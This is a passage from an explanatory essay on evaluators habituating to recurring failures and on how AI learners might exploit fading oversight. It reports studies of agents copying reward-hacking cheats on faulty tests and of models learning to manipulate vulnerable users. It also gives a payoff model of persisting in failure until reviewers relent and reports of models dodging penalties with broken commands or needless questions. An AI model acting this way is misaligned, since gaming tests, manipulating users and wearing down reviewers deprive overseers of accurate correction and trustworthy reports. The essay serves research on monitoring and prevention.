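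The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that Vaughan's account of the Challenger launch attributes too much to culture and too little to power. Events the night before the launch support his argument, because Thiokol's engineers had not come to see the danger as normal. They opposed the launch, and the company's managers overruled them. Similarly, when a manager approves faulty code over a reviewer's objection, the reviewer hasn't become more tolerant, but the record of approvals would look the same as if they had.

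The Columbia investigation board adopted Vaughan's term, but its interpretation of the flight records is not an independent test of her theory. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* notes that she largely wrote chapter 8 of the board's report, which compares the Columbia and Challenger accidents. The flight records themselves are still evidence in their own right.

### The term applied to AI

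In December 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's concept to AI products in his essay *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. One of his main concerns is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an AI model reads. Rehberger argues that companies let models take consequential actions although their output is unreliable, and drop human oversight because nothing has gone wrong so far, mistaking the absence of a successful attack for security. In a post of the same name about the essay, Willison wondered whether anyone would care about prompt injection before it caused serious economic harm.

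This resembles the argument from 112 safe flights, but past success is even weaker evidence when there is an attacker, because attackers can leave a system alone until it has access to something worth stealing. NASA's engineers could also examine burnt O-rings after a near miss, whereas a company may never notice a malicious instruction that its model happened not to follow.

Rehberger's essay is an argument by analogy, so it doesn't measure how far any company's standards have fallen. A company may have a good reason to reduce human approval, so the reduction alone doesn't show normalization of deviance. Anthropic, for example, made its classifier the default after a test in which the classifier blocked many more dangerous commands than people did. One can question that test, but it is a better reason for the change than a run of uneventful sessions.

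### A norm that spreads between agents

AI agents can also pick up bad practices from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments that tested this with more than 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests to run on its code. One test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Agents had instructions not to write code around particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Some cheated by writing code that gave the wrong answer the faulty test expected.

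Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In other experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, which labelled any code that passed the tests as accepted. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. These figures come from one OpenAI model, and results varied among other models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

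The accepted cheat served as a precedent, much as the 1984 justification did for later shuttle flights. Agents often cited the acceptance when explaining why they had copied the cheat. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share that cheated fell from 96% to 68%. A sentence telling agents that code would be accepted if it passed the tests led 30 of 68 agents to cheat without seeing anyone else do so.

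These results show a norm spreading among learners, not an evaluator's response fading. The automatic check applied the same rule to every submission and accepted cheats from the start. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats. Yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated, even though nearly all the cheats they saw were labelled "rejected". Some agents may have copied the method simply because it was a way to pass a test that honest code could not pass.

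When a norm spreads through a group, the group's totals can make it look as if standards are gradually weakening. In networks of 256 agents, each agent saw unlabelled code from six neighbours, and one planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Much of the rise probably came from the cheat reaching more agents, rather than from agents becoming used to cheating, since 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

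Objections worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat. When an honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat in the record had no label, compared with 82% if the record showed that it had already been accepted. In a human organisation, an early objection can still fail. Leon Ray objected to the booster joint four years before the first O-ring burned, but NASA kept the design.

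## Whether a learner could exploit a fading signal

The agents in Vaid's experiments cheated far more often once they could read that a cheat had been accepted. A learner facing a fading response gets no such notice, and it might keep failing in front of a habituated reviewer without having noticed anything about the reviewer. If it keeps failing because it gets too little correction, it needs more, but if it is counting on its evaluator to give up, it may need a different kind of training.

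### Three ways a failure can survive correction

The simplest case is under-correction. Suppose the junior colleague gains nothing by leaving out the input check and is just slow to learn. Suppose also that each note from the reviewer weakens the habit in proportion to the note's strength. If each note is a tenth weaker than the last, even an endless series adds up to only ten times the first (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on). A habit that five full-strength notes would break takes seven fading ones. One that eight would break takes 16, and one that needs ten or more never breaks. If the notes never fall below some minimum strength, the total keeps growing and eventually breaks any habit.

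Training can also reinforce the failure without anyone planning it. Say skipping the check saves the colleague time worth 3 points, and the first note subtracts 10. At first each failure is a net loss, so a colleague who learns by trial and error will skip the check less often. By the twelfth repeat, the note subtracts only 2.8 points. From then on each failure is a net gain, and the same trial and error starts to strengthen the habit.

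The habit has to survive that long, though. Over the first 12 failures, the colleague loses about 36 points more than they gain, and a quick learner would have stopped well before the end. So reinforcement requires something that keeps the failure recurring, such as slow learning. With AI, many copies of one model could also make the same mistake in front of one reviewer, who could then habituate before the developer has updated the model even once.

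Of these, only planning is exploitation in the ordinary sense. A learner with a good enough model of its evaluator could predict that the notes will weaken, and accept the early ones to benefit later.

### When persistence pays

A simple model shows when exploiting a fading signal would be worthwhile. Each failure gives the learner b points. The first failure brings a penalty of p points, and the n-th repeat brings pλ^n, where λ is the fraction of the penalty that remains after each repeat. A point at the next step is worth γ points now, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a point 100 steps away is worth about 0.37.

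Adding up the gains and the penalties over an endless series of failures gives the value of always failing, compared with never failing:

b/(1 − γ) − p/(1 − γλ)

This is positive, so persisting pays, when

b/p > (1 − γ)/(1 − γλ)

The table gives this threshold for λ = 0.9, both when the penalty fades towards zero and when it fades towards half its first value. In the second case, the penalty for the n-th repeat is p(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9^n).

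| Discount factor γ | Threshold for b/p, no floor | Threshold for b/p, floor at half |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignores the future) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.55 |

A learner that ignores the future fails only if the gain exceeds the full first penalty, and it would then fail under a steady evaluator too. A very patient learner needs a gain of only 9% of the first penalty. The colleague's ratio of gain to first penalty is 0.3, so persisting would be worthwhile at γ = 0.99 but not at 0.9. If the penalty never fell below half its initial value, persisting wouldn't be worthwhile at any discount factor.

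Even the patient colleague loses points at first by persisting. The twelfth repeat is the first to bring a net gain on its own, and if we ignore discounting, the colleague doesn't recover the earlier losses until the 33rd failure. If the reviewer changes jobs before then, the colleague ends up with a net loss. Persistence is also less attractive when the signal fades more slowly. With λ = 0.99 instead of 0.9, the threshold for the patient learner rises from 0.09 to 0.50.

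Recovery between failures has much the same effect as a floor. If each failure weakens the reviewer's response by a tenth, and a tenth of the total loss comes back before the next failure, the response settles at about 53% of its original strength, where each failure removes as much as each interval restores. The patient learner's threshold rises to about 0.55. If half the loss comes back each time, the response settles at 91% and there is almost nothing to exploit. A failure that recurs once a day might fit this second case if a night's rest restores half the loss, as it roughly did for eye fixations on security warnings, but a failure that an agent repeats every few minutes in front of one person would not.

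The model leaves out evaluators who get angrier with repetition. Their penalties grow, so λ and the threshold are both above 1, and persisting is worthwhile only if the failure was already worth its full first penalty. The model also assumes that the learner knows λ. A learner that doesn't know it could find out only by incurring the early penalties, and might discover that this evaluator doesn't habituate.

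### Egypt's exercises before October 1973

The best-known human case of a dulled warning preceded Egypt and Syria's attack on Israel in October 1973. Egypt had repeatedly held military exercises near the Suez Canal, for which it called up reservists and then sent them home. That spring, signs of an attack led Israel to raise its readiness at considerable expense, but no attack came. In the autumn, Egypt presented another build-up as an exercise. Israeli military intelligence judged war unlikely until almost the last moment, and Israel began mobilising most of its reserves only hours before the attack on 6 October.

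Egypt's incentive differed from the colleague's because Egypt gained little from the exercises themselves and benefited only on the day when a slow response mattered. But it isn't clear that Egypt planned the whole sequence. President Anwar Sadat later wrote that the spring alarm was a deliberate deception, while some historians think he intended a real attack and postponed it.

Historians also disagree about how much the repetition mattered. The Agranat Commission, Israel's official inquiry, put more weight on a fixed belief among intelligence officers that Egypt would not attack until it had weapons able to strike deep inside Israel. The historian Uri Bar-Joseph puts much of the blame on a few individuals, above all the intelligence chief Eli Zeira, who had been right to dismiss the spring alarm and then dismissed much stronger evidence in October. Israel still put its regular forces on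 their highest alert the day before the attack, so its response had weakened but not disappeared.

Any effect the repeated exercises had on Israel was probably more like that of a run of false alarms than that of a recurring failure, because Israel could not easily tell an exercise from preparations for war. The case still shows that the party under observation can benefit from an observer's weaker response, whether or not that party set out to cause it.

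### Do people who train machines give less feedback over time?

All three routes work only if the evaluator's feedback declines. In early experiments where people trained programs by rewarding and punishing them, feedback did decline, though habituation is only one of several explanations.

Isbell, Kearns and colleagues (2006), in *Cobot in LambdaMOO*, describe Cobot, a program that ran in a text-based online community. Every few minutes, Cobot chose one of nine actions, such as suggesting a topic of conversation or staying silent, and users could reward or punish it. Over five months it took 63,123 actions, and users rewarded or punished about 5% of them (3,171). The feedback came from 254 users, most of whom soon lost interest. Only 15 responded to 50 or more actions.

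Average feedback fell over the five months, even when Isbell and colleagues counted rewards and punishments together. It also fell for two of the most dedicated trainers, although Cobot had learned what both of them liked. One liked "roll calls", a kind of group word game, and Cobot came to choose them 99% of the time for that user. Isbell and colleagues concluded that satisfied users saw no need to keep rewarding good behaviour or to punish the occasional mistake. They also observed that users got bored with features they had once enjoyed.

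Ignoring a rare mistake by a program that mostly pleases you may be sensible. It differs from habituation to a recurring failure, but it has a similar effect on the learner because the last few mistakes go uncorrected.

In *How humans teach agents*, Knox, Glass and colleagues studied feedback more systematically, using a learning method called TAMER. A TAMER program predicts how much its trainer will like each possible action and picks the one with the highest prediction. In this study, the program learned to play Tetris from people who pressed one key for a good move and another for a bad one. Some of the researchers expected trainers to give much less feedback once the program played reasonably well, which might make it play worse. To test this, the team told some participants that they were training the program and others that they were only critiquing a recording. The two groups gave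 feedback about equally often, and their programs played about equally well.

In a second experiment, the less often the trainer had recently responded, the more likely the program was to choose a move it rated as poor. Across all participants, this did not reliably increase feedback, and programs that always chose their best move ended up playing better. Among people who had trained their programs successfully, Knox and colleagues found that programs that adjusted to the trainer's attention received more feedback than those that always chose their best move. But that analysis compared groups of 10 and 16 people, the difference was marginally significant, and the extra feedback didn't improve the programs' play.

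This experiment is unusual because the learner's behaviour depended on how attentive its trainer was. But Knox and colleagues programmed that dependence, so the learner didn't discover it. It also penalised the trainer for lapses of attention, whereas a learner exploiting a fading signal would benefit from them. If the result among successful trainers is real, it also suggests a limit on exploitation, since visibly worse behaviour may bring back the feedback whose fading had benefited the learner.

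### Feedback that depends on the learner's habits

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people judge an action by itself or against what the learner usually does. Participants trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. They rated each step on a scale from −50 (severe punishment) to 50 (generous reward). The dog followed a script. For two rounds it behaved badly, tolerably or well, depending on the group. In the third, every dog took the same tolerable route, which avoided the green squares but was longer than necessary.

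The first step of that third round got an average rating of 9.8 from people whose dog had behaved badly before, −18.3 from those whose dog had behaved tolerably and −10.8 from those whose dog had behaved well. So people tended to reward a mediocre step after bad behaviour and to punish it otherwise.

A learner that simply collects rewards could therefore do well by getting worse and then improving again. MacGlashan and colleagues note that programs which treated human feedback as a reward to maximise often fell into unintended cycles that kept earning positive feedback. However, most of the people with the tolerable dog still punished it the third time they watched it take the same detour. Three rounds are too few to say much about habituation, and the ratings reported for that step come only from the last round.

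MacGlashan and colleagues propose that human feedback resembles what reinforcement learning calls an advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the total future reward the learner can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then acts as usual. V(s) is the total it can expect if it acts as usual from the start. The advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better it is to take the action than to act as usual.

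In the colleague's case, suppose omitting the check is worth 1, a partial check 5 and a full check 10. If the colleague always omits the check, V is 1. Omitting it again has an advantage of 1 − 1 = 0, while a partial check would have an advantage of +4 and a full check +9. An evaluator who gave feedback this way would not punish a failure that had become the learner's only behaviour, and the reason would be neither tiredness nor habituation. MacGlashan and colleagues make a similar point about good behaviour. Earlier studies had found that trainers taper their feedback, which could be because they were tired or because they were adjusting to what the learner now did by habit.

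Correction can still work under these conditions if the learner sometimes tries something better and the evaluator praises it. MacGlashan and colleagues built a learning method, COACH, that treats feedback as an advantage, meaning how much better or worse an action is than the learner's current behavior. COACH makes no change when the evaluator is silent. They proved that it converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve, if the feedback does measure this advantage.

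TAMER doesn't have that protection. MacGlashan and colleagues used it to train a small wheeled robot to stay still when it saw a ball and drive forward when it saw a cylinder. The trainer had rewarded staying in rapid bursts. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed still and the trainer rewarded it once, but the robot then drove forward. TAMER had used the single reward to update its estimate of how much the trainer liked staying, and that estimate fell below the one for driving.

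Weaker punishment could presumably lead a learner back to a failure in the same way. If TAMER predicts −4 for a failure and −2 for the alternative, a punishment of only −1 raises its estimate for the failure, and after enough of these it will choose the failure. TAMER selects actions by predicted immediate feedback alone, so this would be reinforcement without planning. The survey *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generalises from COACH that a signal defined relative to the learner's current competence is closer to an advantage than to a fixed reward. A learning method that assumes a fixed reward may therefore misinterpret an evaluator's changing reactions, whatever the cause.

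### Learners that influence their own reward

To exploit a fading signal on purpose, a learner has to give up reward now to change the reward it gets later. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested when learners discover incentives to do this. In one test, a program repeatedly chooses to "cooperate" or "defect". Cooperating lowers its current reward by half a point but raises its next reward by a full point. Always cooperating earns 0 per round and always defecting earns −0.5, but a program that maximizes only its current reward should defect. A learner that accepts a fresh evaluator's penalties to face a more lenient one later is making the same basic trade.

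Krueger and colleagues trained programs to maximize only their score in the current round, and simple ones almost always defected, as intended. They then added an outer loop of training that ran several programs side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With this loop, large populations often learned to cooperate, although each program's own learning rule was as short-sighted as before. Programs that happened to cooperate tended to score better, so the outer loop copied them.

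Another short-sighted method, Q-learning, failed even without an outer loop. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. It usually repeated its last move, so the reward earned by cooperating usually arrived when it was cooperating again, and the program credited that reward to the current move instead of the previous one.

Short-sighted training therefore doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour. A developer who keeps whichever version of a model wins the most approval is also running an outer loop, and might unintentionally select a version that benefits from its evaluators' habituation. Krueger and colleagues mostly removed the effect in their tests by moving each program to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another program inherited the benefit of its investment. But this didn't work in their simulation of a news recommender, and none of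 their environments included an evaluator who habituates.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to that case, because the person changes in its models. In one example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. At first Bob would rate this at −100, but exposure converts him, and from then on he rates it at 100. If the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, converting him is the best policy whenever it plans more than two steps ahead.

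Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for settings with two possible reward functions and predictable effects, where a person who has changed cannot change back. If the system can earn a clearly higher average reward after the person changes than it ever could without the change, influencing the person is optimal over a long enough horizon.

A fading penalty is like a gradual version of this. As γ approaches 1 in the payoff model, the threshold falls to the floor of the penalty, so a patient enough learner gains whenever b exceeds the penalty that a fully habituated evaluator still applies. However, habituated responses tend to recover, so "no way back" describes most evaluators poorly.

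Scoring everything by the person's initial standards removes the direct benefit of making them more lenient, but it can also keep outdated standards in force. The reviewer would have to judge the twentieth missing check as they judged the first, even if an engineer had since added a filter that made the missing check harmless. Carroll and colleagues call this problem lock-in, and they show that optimising for someone's initial preferences can still give a system an incentive to change that person. They compare eight possible objectives and conclude that each either encourages some unwanted influence or makes the system impractically cautious. They liken the usual way of training language models on human feedback to an objective that uses the person's final standards. If a reviewer rated a whole series of failures at the end, they would judge all of them by the standards they held when most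 habituated.

*MONA* (2025) offers a more practical approach. The system optimises only its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how much each action improves its future prospects. It therefore has no incentive to pursue a strategy whose reward comes later unless the overseer can see why the first step is good. An overseer is unlikely to approve a failure on the grounds that it will make them more tolerant, so this should remove the incentive to plan for habituation. It doesn't help once the overseer has habituated, because the failure then earns reward immediately. *MONA* accepts a trade-off of this kind, reducing multi-step reward hacking but leaving the single-step kind, which it describes as easier to address.

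*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) reports the closest experiment with language models. They trained models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom responded well to manipulation. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and behaved appropriately with everyone else. A trained model can therefore learn which evaluators will tolerate misbehaviour. But the experiment didn't test whether repetition made users more lenient, and a model could learn to recognise lenient users without planning to make users lenient.

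### Training on live approvals

Whether any of this could happen in practice depends partly on whose reactions a system learns from. Cursor, a coding tool company, trains its Tab feature on which suggestions users accept or reject. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, and Cursor releases new versions of the model frequently throughout the day. It says this is unusual because most other providers use fixed datasets or paid raters. For Composer, its coding agent, Cursor turns users' interactions into rewards and produces a new version every five hours.

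If users start accepting a mistake they used to reject, a system like this could learn from their acceptance by the same evening. Pooling feedback from many people gives some protection, because one tired user hardly affects the total and the model gains little by wearing down any one of them. It gives much less protection if thousands of users see the same mistake and get used to it around the same time.

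Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe a possible feedback loop. A tired overseer approves a plan because its explanation reads fluently. Training counts the approval as a success, so the agent learns to produce more confident summaries and plans that are easier to skim, which further weaken the overseer's judgement. This can happen without any developer intending it, whenever the agent is trained to win approval but the real goal is well-checked work.

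The argument is that reinforcement could teach a learner to exploit a fading signal, and most of its parts are plausible. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) reports that a majority of human reviewers approve AI agents' code more often, and with less scrutiny, over time. Mitchell and colleagues also raise the possibility that an agent could plan by predicting what an overseer won't inspect. But theirs is a position paper and doesn't show that the reinforcement loop has occurred in any deployed system.

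Some learners find ways around live feedback. According to daily.dev, a site that summarises articles for programmers, Cursor found that its model had learned to issue broken commands to avoid negative rewards, and to put off making edits by asking unnecessary questions. Both tactics avoid the penalty from the start, so a learner that finds one may have little reason to keep repeating a failure until people stop objecting to it.

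### What a fixed reward model blocks

Many language models learn from people less directly. Raters compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second program, the reward model, to predict which answer a rater would prefer. The language model then learns from the reward model's scores. If the reward model stays unchanged and scores each answer separately, it penalizes the thousandth example of a flaw as much as the first. In the payoff model, λ is then 1, so there is no fading for the language model to exploit.

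Using many raters helps too, because each of them may see a particular flaw only a few times. But a reward model can't restore a response that had already faded when the raters labelled the data. Suppose each rater sees the flaw 20 times and their objection weakens by a tenth each time. The average objection is then about 44% of the first one, and the reward model learns that weaker penalty. If each rater sees the flaw only twice, the average is 95%. A language model trained on the 44% penalty would gain from any flaw whose benefit exceeds it, from the first time the flaw appears and without needing any knowledge of the raters.

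A reward model that does not habituate to a flaw may also fail to detect it, however often it recurs. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) trained a language model on conversations with simulated patients. Its replies often began with "Okay", and a reward model that could see the earlier replies might have penalised such repetition. So the experiment also included conversations of up to four replies, with the reward model reading everything said so far. The reward model was still easy to game. The language model exploited some of the same patterns as in single replies, including asking several questions at once. The penalty for these patterns was too weak from the start, rather than fading with repetition.

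### Two answers with the same flaw

Comparisons have another weakness, which affects even the most alert rater. Most methods assume that the probability of preferring one answer depends on the difference between the two answers' scores. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) examines three accounts of what people are comparing. The simplest, called partial return, is that they compare the total reward in each option.

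Call the scores r_A and r_B. A common formula for the probability that the rater prefers A is

1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the rater prefers A about 73% of the time. If both answers also contain the same serious flaw, with a penalty of 3, their scores fall to −1 and −2. The difference is still 1, so the rater still prefers A 73% of the time. The choice doesn't reveal the flaw, and a rater who is horrified by it would give the same labels as one who no longer notices it.

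This gets worse as a failure becomes more common. If each answer independently has the flaw with probability f, the share of pairs in which exactly one answer has it is 2f(1 − f).

| Answers with the flaw | Pairs that can reveal it |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 18% |
| 99% | 2% |

A model that always makes the mistake would therefore get no correction for it when raters compare its own answers with each other, and its developers might wrongly conclude that the raters had stopped caring. As with COACH, the learner needs to produce something better now and then. Comparing its answers with another model's, or having raters score each answer separately, would also reveal the flaw, though raters scoring answers separately may penalize it less over time, which can't happen when they compare two equally flawed answers.

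### What no experiment has shown

No published study has shown a trained system learning to persist in a failure because its evaluator's response was fading. The parts of this behavior have only been studied separately, and the evidence for them varies. Trainers sometimes give less feedback over time, language models can learn to treat lenient evaluators differently, and simple programs can learn to give up reward now for more later.

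A simulation could safely test whether a learner can exploit a fading signal. Researchers would train some learners with an evaluator whose penalties fade and others with one whose penalties stay constant, then give all of them a new evaluator. If the learners trained with fading penalties failed more often, that would show that fading had preserved the habit of failing, but not how. If they kept failing whether or not they could tell that the evaluator was new, and whether or not its penalties would ever fade, the cause would probably be under-correction or reinforcement.

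A learner that stopped when a new evaluator arrived and resumed once that evaluator had become lenient would be more sophisticated, but it would not need a plan either. Williams and Carroll's models already adjusted to individual users. A learner would show planning most clearly if it accepted full penalties from a fresh evaluator when the series was long enough for later gains to outweigh them, and behaved well when the series was too short. With the colleague's numbers and no discounting, the threshold would be 33 failures.

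## Measuring the decline and preventing it

No study has yet directly tested whether evaluators' signals fade when one agent keeps making the same real mistake. If they don't, a learner has no fading signal to exploit. Researchers could test this by having code reviewers evaluate a coding agent whose mistakes the researchers control.

### An experiment on recurrence

Each reviewer judges 200 submissions from the agent, 40 of them faulty. For half of the reviewers, chosen at random, all 40 faulty submissions leave out the input check, each time in different code. The other half see 40 different faults, including one missing input check near the start. Both groups work for the same time and see the same proportion of faulty submissions. At the end, every reviewer gets another missing input check, then a kind of fault neither group has seen, then one more missing input check.

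As in the EEG experiment suggested earlier, the faults should be matched for severity and visibility, and which fault recurs should vary between reviewers. Rejections must also keep the fault out of the product, even though the agent never improves. Otherwise, reviewers might reasonably stop objecting because it achieves nothing.

The likely explanations for a decline predict different results:

| Explanation | Where objections fall | New fault | Missing check straight after it | Sound code |
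|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Mainly in the recurring group | Most reviewers object | Objections partly return | No change |
| Fatigue | In both groups | Many reviewers miss it | Many reviewers miss it | No change, or more objections |
| Stricter criterion for every fault | In both groups | Fewer reviewers object | Fewer reviewers object | Fewer objections |
| Belief that this fault is harmless | Only in the recurring group | Most reviewers object | Objections stay low | No change |

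Habituation and a changed belief differ only in the fourth column. A negative result there would be hard to interpret, because the new fault might be too mild to restore a habituated response. The researchers should therefore also ask reviewers, after their last decision, how serious a missing check is and why. A reviewer who believes a missing check is harmless can give a reason. One who calls it minor but can't say why it is safe has probably shifted their standard for that one fault. A habituated reviewer may well call it serious and be surprised to learn how many missing checks they approved.

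Some reviewers should get sound code in place of the new fault, to check that objections don't return just because a few minutes have passed. A third group should see the same missing check from 40 different agents, to show whether it matters that the failures come from a single agent. The researchers should then repeat the experiment with the submissions spread over several weeks, since widely spaced repetitions may produce a more lasting decline.

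### Seeded failures at airports

Outside an experiment, an organisation rarely knows how many failures its evaluators miss, so it can't calculate what share they catch. Seeded failures get around this, because whoever inserts a known error can check whether the evaluator objected to it.

Airports do this on a large scale with threat image projection. While a security officer inspects X-ray images of passengers' bags, a computer adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to 1% to 4% of them. An officer who suspects a threat presses a button and immediately learns whether the computer added it. If it did, the officer then inspects the original image.

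Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million inserted images that 728 officers had inspected at a European airport over four years. They compared officers' scores on these images with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their bags. An increase of one standard deviation in an officer's score was associated with nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. Seeded failures can therefore measure an evaluator's ability to detect real ones.

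The average catch rate at this airport rose over the four years, to around 90%, but this is weak evidence about whether people habituate to recurring failures. The airport had two libraries of about 1,000 images each, and officers inspected an average of 345 inserted images every six months. At that pace, someone who stayed for all four years would have seen each image only once or twice, although most weapons appeared from several angles. Experience, training and staff selection could all have raised the catch rate, and Buser and colleagues couldn't separate their effects from that of familiarity with the images.

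Seeding can also track fatigue. In *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments*, Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues (2024) analysed 642,035 inserted images from another two-year dataset. The catch rate fell as a screening session went on, and fell faster when officers had more bags to inspect per minute. But the effect was tiny. An extra standard deviation of time at the screen lowered the odds of a catch by about 2.5%, or less than half a percentage point if the catch rate is 80%. Sessions lasted about 20 minutes before officers moved to a different task, so the data can't show how far performance would drop over a whole day.

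### How many seeded failures it takes

Suppose a software company wants to know whether its reviewers' catch rate has fallen from 80% to 60% between two periods. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall that large, using an ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level. The number of seeded failures it needs in each period is

n = (1.96 √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3) + 0.84 √(0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4))² / (0.8 − 0.6)²

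The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection, and 0.7 is the average of the two catch rates. The result is just over 81, so the company needs 82 seeded failures per period. It would need 294 to detect a fall from 80% to 70%.

A reviewer who handles 50 submissions a week would take more than a year to see 82 seeded failures if the company seeds 2.9% of submissions, the rate at the airport Buser and colleagues studied. The company could pool the results of many reviewers, but the average might then not reveal a collapse in one person's catch rate. The formula also treats every decision as independent, and decisions by the same reviewer usually aren't, so a pooled sample may need to be larger.

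Comparing reviewers with each other also takes many test images. Buser and colleagues found that each officer had to see roughly 100 inserted images before 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between officers. Reaching 80%, the minimum they recommend when a score can affect someone's job, took an average of 214 images per officer.

To show that habituation caused a fall in the catch rate, the company would have to seed both the familiar fault and new ones, and find that the rate fell only for the familiar fault. If that rate fell from 80% to 60% while the rate for new faults stayed at 80%, the company would need about 142 seeded failures of each type in each of the two periods to detect the difference, or 568 in all. Each new fault could be used only once, so the company would have to invent 284 of them. Few organisations will do this routinely, so a more realistic plan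 is to monitor the overall catch rate and investigate the cause if it drops.

### How seeding can mislead

Evaluators may learn to recognise the fakes. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 officers rate 600 images with inserted threats. The officers judged that 34% looked wrong, for instance because a weapon seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or lay where no attacker would hide it. The figure was 65% for threats inserted among loose items in a tray and 8% for those inserted in a bag. The officers had just spent an hour learning what to look for, so they may notice fewer of these flaws at work. Still, someone who learns to spot them could score well without getting better at finding real weapons.

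This may be one reason officers did better on inserted images than in covert tests, where they caught 79% of the prohibited items. Buser and colleagues warn that an officer who scores 90% on inserted images shouldn't be expected to catch 90% of real threats. They consider the scores more useful for comparing officers or following changes over time.

Covert tests have a similar weakness if evaluators recognise the testers. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at most US airports, hired a contractor to repeat, at 40 airports, covert tests that local staff had been running. *Aviation Security* (2016), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that officers did worse against the contractor's testers. This was probably because they had often known about the local tests or recognised the testers, since officials at seven of the ten airports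 GAO contacted had trouble finding testers whom nobody would know. The results are classified, so the size of the gap isn't public.

People can also misread a test result by comparing it with a different kind of test. According to Good Morning America, undercover teams reported in 2015 that airport officers had failed to stop them 95% of the time. GAO explains that testers that year hid the items on their bodies, so the failure rate reflects the performance of body scanners and searches as well as the officers. It therefore can't be compared with scores from inserted X-ray images.

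Seeding also changes the behaviour it measures. *Why stop after 20 minutes?* (Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2020) found that the share of bags containing a threat shifted officers' criterion for reporting one. A company that seeds failures for one month a year may therefore measure unusually alert reviewers and overestimate how many failures they catch in the other eleven months. Seeding a recurring failure also exposes reviewers to it more often. If the junior colleague leaves out the input check 20 times in a period and the company adds 82 seeded cases, reviewers see the fault about five times as often. The extra exposure could cause some of the habituation the company is trying to detect, or the feedback after each seeded case could hide that habituation by keeping reviewers alert.

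Officers who only ever see inserted threats may relax when feedback shows that a suspicious object wasn't inserted, even though it could then be a real bomb. The airport's system also didn't record false alarms in a usable form, so Buser and colleagues couldn't calculate sensitivity or the criterion. A software company could avoid this problem by also seeding sound code that it has checked carefully.

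### Fewer and better alarms

Remedies for a fading response act on different parts of it. Cutting needless alarms, changing evaluators and varying a warning's appearance all act mainly on attention. Written standards act on the criterion, and with a log of recurrences, nobody has to remember earlier failures.

Removing needless alarms reduces repetition and also makes the remaining alarms more reliable, which gives people a better reason to answer them. Hospitals have shown that the first part is achievable:

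| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| New default settings in an intensive care unit | Alarms fell from 64,500 to 49,319 |
| Nurse training with a manual | Alarms fell from 694 to 522, and the false share from 79.5% to 48.9% |
| Heart and breathing limits adjusted by 15% | Non-actionable alarms fell by 43% |

*Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* reports that alarm fatigue did not improve even though alarms fell by about 24%. A nurse may hardly notice hearing three alarms instead of four. Only 24 of the 39 nurses who answered the first survey completed the second, so the study could also have missed a modest improvement.

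The nurse-training result in *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* looks more impressive, but its percentages imply that true alarms rose from about 141 to about 262. The patients may have differed between the two periods, or better settings may have picked up events that the monitors had missed before. Either way, removing false alarms can't account for all of the fall in the share of alarms that were false.

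Clemenson and Tellson reported no loss of patient safety in the third study, which was done in the US and is summarised in *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (2026). All three studies compared alarms before and after a change, and none showed that nurses answered the remaining alarms faster.

There is better evidence on whether reducing alarms is safe. Pu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment*, ran a randomised trial on 18 wards in Melbourne. The alarms sound when a patient at risk of falling gets up, and earlier research had found that 52% of alarms were false. The wards began with their usual alarms, then switched at randomly assigned times to using few or none. Before the trial, hospital representatives agreed to tolerate at most two extra falls per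 1,000 occupied bed days.

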